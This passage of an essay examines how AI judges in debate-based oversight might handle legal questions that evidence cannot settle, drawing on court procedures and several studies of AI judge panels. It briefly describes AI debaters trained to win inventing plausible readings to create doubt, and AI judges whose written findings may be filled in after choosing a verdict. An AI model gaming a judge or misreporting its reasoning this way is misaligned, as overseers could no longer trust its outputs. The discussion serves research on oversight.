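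Courts use panels to reduce the influence of one person's opinions, but panels don't reliably help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. None of the methods for combining AI judges produced a significant improvement, even with panels of up to seven. When copies of one model deliberated, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Unanimity among copies of one model is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

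### Four ways to mark a judge without an answer key

Experimenters can still measure a judge's consistency, its resistance to skilled advocates, its agreement with experts, and whether both sides accept its reasons. Each measure can expose bad judging, but a judge can do well on any of them and still be wrong.

If a question has a right answer and a judge gives both answers to it, one of them is wrong. Reversing the order of the arguments changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict in 11.2 percent of cases, so at least 5.6 percent of all its verdicts in that test were wrong, whichever answers were right. For GPT-5 nano, the minimum is 28.9 percent. The test cannot set a maximum error rate, because a judge that always rules for the government never contradicts itself but would be wrong whenever the government should lose.

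Consistency is also easy to produce. Suppose a model bans the memorial truck in 70 percent of runs and allows it in 30 percent. If the experimenters run it 21 times and report the majority verdict, they will report a ban about 97 percent of the time. The verdict is much more stable, but no more likely to be right if the model's more frequent verdict is wrong. Reporting only the majority also hides how divided the runs were.

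**Resistance to advocates.** A judge should be open to some persuasion, because a good advocate sometimes wins by noticing something important, such as a misplaced quotation mark that seems to repeal a statute. A coin toss, or a judge who never reads the arguments, has a persuadability of zero. Suttle and Lillis don't claim that any particular level is correct, and they treat how much influence is too much as a political question. A debate organiser can run the park debate twice and have the debaters exchange sides. If the same position wins both times, the difference in the debaters' skill didn't decide the case, though the judge's own bias may have.

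Agreement with experts is a weak standard when two experts barely agree with each other. Experts who do agree may all be wrong, and a score for agreeing with them can quickly go out of date, as it would have when *Bostock* rejected the appeals courts' earlier view of Title VII.

One way to test a decision is to ask the losing side whether it describes their case fairly, answers their best argument and relies only on claims that passed the checks. This would catch a judge who ignores half the debate. But both sides can accept reasons that rest on a shared mistake, such as when neither debater has noticed that the council repealed the park rule last year. The reasons may also have little to do with the verdict. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character in their reasons, and Suttle and Lillis noticed that the AI judges occasionally gave verdicts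 that seemed to contradict their own reasoning.

Experimenters can test a judge's stated reasons by changing a fact that is irrelevant to them, as Spamann and Klöhn did. If a judge says that the truck must be removed because it has wheels and an engine, the experimenters can rerun the debate with a truck that honours a less popular war. A different verdict would show that something besides the wheels and engine had mattered.

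An AI judge that always followed the plain wording of a statute could pass this test and do well on all four measures, as long as the experts and both sides shared its view of how to read statutes. In *Riggs*, it would give Elmer Palmer his grandfather's estate however well the other heirs' lawyers argued, even though the majority of the court thought that was the wrong answer.

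## What can a debate do with a question that evidence does not settle?

No test of an AI judge can show which interpretive method is right. But the people who run a debate can reduce how much depends on the judge's opinion, show where that opinion affected the decision, or give that part of the decision to someone else. Courts have procedures for all three, and researchers have tried AI versions of some of them.

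### Agree the facts before arguing

In a lawsuit, the two sides can stipulate a fact, which means they agree to treat it as true so neither has to prove it. In the park dispute, they might stipulate the wording of the rule and the council's plan to bolt the truck to a pedestal. Courts generally accept stipulations of fact but decide the law for themselves, even when both sides agree about it. An AI debate should have the same limit, because both debaters can make the same mistake about the law.

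Taking facts out of dispute can also help judges agree. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided the case of Ali Hemani, a marijuana user charged under a law that bars regular drug users from having guns. The government said it didn't need to show that Hemani was dangerous and argued that every regular user is. *Supreme Court limits power of federal government to disarm drug users* (Fritze, 2026) reports that all nine justices rejected this argument, although gun cases usually divide them. But the ruling they agreed on was narrow. The Court didn't decide whether the government may disarm addicts or users it can show to be dangerous, so those questions will probably return.

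Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had AI models look for agreement themselves. Two models answered expert-level multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept 620 on which exactly one model was right. In a debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, both models tried to find the right answer. On each turn they identified the crux, meaning the premise or step they disagreed on, and then either kept their own answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

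That judge was right 62.1 percent of the time after disagreement resolution, 49.2 percent after a debate, and 57 percent after reading the two models' arguments without any exchange between them.

The judge contributed very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of their 607 shared answers, including the wrong ones. A judge that always followed the more accurate model would have scored 64.6 percent, but it would have had to identify that model. Still, the models often moved towards the truth. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model started out right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, Jiang and colleagues assumed honest advisers, and debate did slightly better with stronger judges.

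Every question in the study had a right answer, but agreement between two models is much less useful on a question of interpretive method. If both lean towards textualism, they may quickly agree that a rule's purpose can't narrow its wording, and the judge would never hear the argument that divides lawyers. It would be safer to use this procedure for the checkable claims, have the models name the key question that remains, and then have them debate it.

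### Report the findings apart from the verdict

A jury normally returns a general verdict, which names the winner and gives no reasons. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Federal Special Verdicts* quotes a comparison of general verdicts to the oracle of Delphi. Under Rule 49 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a US court can instead ask the jury for a special verdict, a written finding on each issue of fact, and then apply the law to those findings.

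A debate about a contested text also needs a place to record choices that no evidence settles. Suppose a resident sues to keep the memorial truck out of the park. The AI judge's verdict might look like this:

| Type | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | The rule says "No vehicles in the park" and doesn't define "vehicle" | Both debaters accept it |
| Agreed | The council will bolt the truck to a pedestal | Both debaters accept it |
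| Finding | The preamble gives the rule's purpose as protecting people on foot from traffic | Exact match with the official text |
| Finding | Most residents would call the truck a vehicle even on its pedestal | Survey of 1,000 residents |
| Finding | On its pedestal, the truck can't hit anyone | Engineer's report, which the resident doesn't dispute |
| Choice | A rule's stated purpose may narrow its plain wording | No check settles this, and the opposite choice would ban the truck |
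| Verdict | The council may put up the truck | Follows from the entries above |

A reviewer could accept every fact in this table and still reverse the verdict by rejecting the one choice. A program could also work out the result from the other entries and flag a verdict that doesn't follow. Courts have a similar safeguard for juries that return a general verdict with written answers. If the answers contradict each other and at least one contradicts the verdict, *Rule 49* requires the court either to send the jury back to reconsider or to order a new trial, instead of entering judgment.

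Writing out a verdict like this takes little extra time, but each debater will try to label its preferred claims as findings, so the other side needs a chance to argue that a "finding" is a choice. The table also doesn't prove that the judge reasoned in this order. It may have decided to allow the truck first and then filled in the rows. Experimenters can test for this by running the debate again after telling the judge that it can't use the rule's purpose to narrow the wording. If the judge now finds that residents wouldn't call the truck a vehicle, its findings depend on the result they support.

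### Fix the interpretive method in advance

The organisers could also make the choice themselves before the debate starts. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes AI judges more consistent. They took 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked five open models whether AI replies in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

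The researchers then chose the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and told all five models to interpret them using the same strategy. They tried 12 strategies, including a narrow reading similar to textualism, a broad one similar to purposivism, and ten based on legal canons. Over 5,000 conversations, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instructions. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

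A second experiment changed the rules themselves. One model played 12 interpreters, each using a different strategy, while another model reworded five rules to make the interpreters agree. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the interpreters say that a reply complies, entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among 12 gives about 0.41. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413, which fell to 0.033 after the model changed the rule to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

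Some of that agreement may come from changing what a rule requires. The model changed a duty to "respect" everyone's privacy into a duty not to "infringe upon" it, and entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. A reply about cooking clearly infringes nobody's privacy, but interpreters could disagree about whether it shows respect for privacy. The new wording may be easier to apply because it requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a revision matches what the rule's author intended. A town council could use this method to improve its park rule, but a judge who used it during a dispute would be amending the law.

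Consistency also can't show that the organisers chose the right method. Five judges told to follow the plain wording may all ban the truck, while the same five told to follow the purpose may all allow it. Each panel would have an entropy of zero, but the two rulings can't both be right. Giovannelli and Kent (2026) found something similar in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, which deals with questions where any position could in principle lose to a better argument. The system of values they gave the AI judge determined the overall direction of the debate. Whoever writes a judge's instructions may therefore have decided many cases before hearing them. One argument for publishing the method is that people can then object to it before they know whom it will help.

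The instructions will need interpreting too. Suppose they require following ordinary meaning unless the result is absurd. One debater will call it absurd that a town can't honour its dead in its own park, and the other will call it merely unfortunate. Adding a definition of "absurd" gives them another text to argue about. The instructions must also rank the canons, because canons conflict. *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation (2024)* argues that the US Supreme Court has never created a predictable hierarchy of interpretive rules that binds later courts, so the organisers can't copy one from the Court. A fixed method can still settle the cases its wording clearly covers, which may be most of them.

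### Use a default rule

Default rules, such as the closure rules that Baude and Sachs describe, let a judge decide a case without claiming to have found the text's true meaning, whether or not the rules count as law. The best-known rule is lenity, which resolves doubt about what a criminal statute means in the defendant's favour. It protects people from punishment that the legislature never clearly authorised, but it may free someone whom the legislature did mean to punish.

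The judge still has to decide how much doubt is enough to apply the rule of lenity. Harawa writes in *Reviving lenity* that some courts apply it whenever reasonable doubt remains after using the ordinary tools of interpretation. Others require a "grievous ambiguity", a phrase the Supreme Court used in 1974 and has never clearly explained. Every federal appeals court has used both standards.

Supreme Court justices disagreed about how to read unclear criminal laws in *Wooden v. United States* (2022). A federal law sets a 15-year minimum sentence for having a gun after three violent felonies committed on "occasions different from one another". FindLaw recounts that William Wooden had stolen from ten storage units in one building, breaking through the walls between them, and had pleaded guilty to ten burglaries. All nine justices held that the law didn't justify his longer sentence. But Neil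 Gorsuch wanted courts to apply the rule of lenity, resolving reasonable doubts in favour of liberty, while Brett Kavanaugh thought the rule should "rarely if ever" play a role, because judges can usually resolve hard questions of interpretation by other means.

Suppose an AI judge puts the chance that a criminal statute covers the defendant's conduct at 70 percent. The defendant wins if lenity applies whenever the doubt exceeds 10 percent, but loses if it applies only when the two readings are almost equally likely. The organisers can write either threshold into the rules, but nobody can test whether the judge's 70 percent is accurate, because there is no answer key.

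A default rule also rewards one side for making the text look unclear. An AI debater trained to win for defendants would learn to invent plausible alternative readings, and the judge might mistake a clever reading for evidence of real doubt. Organisers could guard against this by requiring survey evidence that ordinary readers disagree about what the text means.

Under a clear-statement rule, a court won't read a statute to have a particular effect unless the legislature has said so plainly. The major questions doctrine, for example, requires a US agency to have clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Deciding who deserves the benefit of the doubt is a value choice. *New Grounds for Lenity (2025)* objects that the Supreme Court uses the major questions doctrine to give regulated industries that benefit, but reads criminal statutes broadly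 without giving defendants the same benefit under the rule of lenity.

Courts can also defer to another institution. From 1984, US courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to use their own judgment. Defaults can also conflict. Many federal courts defer to the US Sentencing Commission's comments on its own guidelines even when this lengthens a sentence, while lenity would favour a shorter one. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which campaigns against such deference, asks the Supreme Court to end it in *NCLA to SCOTUS* (2026).

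Deferring to the legislature seems more democratic, but judges may disagree about what it decided. In May 2026 the Supreme Court considered a statute that lets courts reduce a prison sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons". Congress had reduced the penalties for some gun crimes, but not for people already sentenced. National Law Review's *In Two Sentencing Cases, Supreme Court Sets Limits on Compassionate Release* explains that the majority refused to count the resulting gap in sentences as extraordinary and compelling, because new sentencing laws don't normally apply to old sentences. The three dissenting justices thought Congress had left the matter to the Sentencing Commission, which allowed courts to consider the gap.

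### Abstain, ask a panel or refer the question

A judge who abstains avoids presenting a guess as law, but may leave most cases undecided. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, keeping only the human verdicts given with at least 85 percent confidence raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75 percent but discarded 72.4 percent of the verdicts. At those rates, a system that heard 1,000 disputes would decide 276, get about 69 of those wrong, and leave 724 undecided. Abstaining also isn't neutral, because if the council needs permission for the truck and the judge never answers, the truck stays out.

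Adding more AI judges would cost less than hiring people, but the extra votes may add little information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the key, so the task resembles predicting how ordinary readers would understand a sentence. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth from the average correlation φ between the models' errors:

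effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel scored 72 percent and its best single member 71.8 percent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found an even stronger overlap in confident mistakes. When one model was confidently wrong, the other AI judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, compared with about half expected if their errors had been independent.

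Requiring judges to agree can make them less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, requiring consensus from three copies of one model lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, so variety among judges helps. For a contested law, a panel is probably most useful for showing where opinions divide. Organisers could include judges told to use different interpretive methods and publish how they split, without treating the majority view as proof of the right reading.

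Of the responses here, only handing the question to people makes someone accountable for the answer. Voters can remove a council, and a higher court can overrule a lower one. People may be no better than an AI judge at finding a right answer, if one exists, but the public can demand reasons from them and replace them.

The system needs a way to decide which questions to refer to people, and disagreement between models is a poor test. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and got about 29 of those wrong. Referring only the disputed questions would have given people 681 to answer and still missed those errors. In law, the models might all agree only because they favour the same interpretive method.

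A better test, as in *Bostock*, is whether a different answer to an open step would change the verdict. The judge could then send only that step to people and keep the rest of the case. US federal courts do something similar when they certify a question, asking a state's highest court to settle an unclear point of state law. This can take months, but one answer can decide many cases. If 50 of 1,000 park disputes depend on open steps, and in 40 of them the open step is whether a rule's purpose may narrow its plain wording, a single ruling would resolve those 40.

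Without such rulings, an AI judge could refer every contested case to officials and decide only the easy ones. Debaters who expect to lose would also ask for a referral to gain time. The rules could require them to show that the disputed step affects the verdict and that no earlier ruling covers it. Even then, officials with too many referrals may approve whatever the AI judge suggests, so they should see both debaters' arguments before they see the judge's answer.
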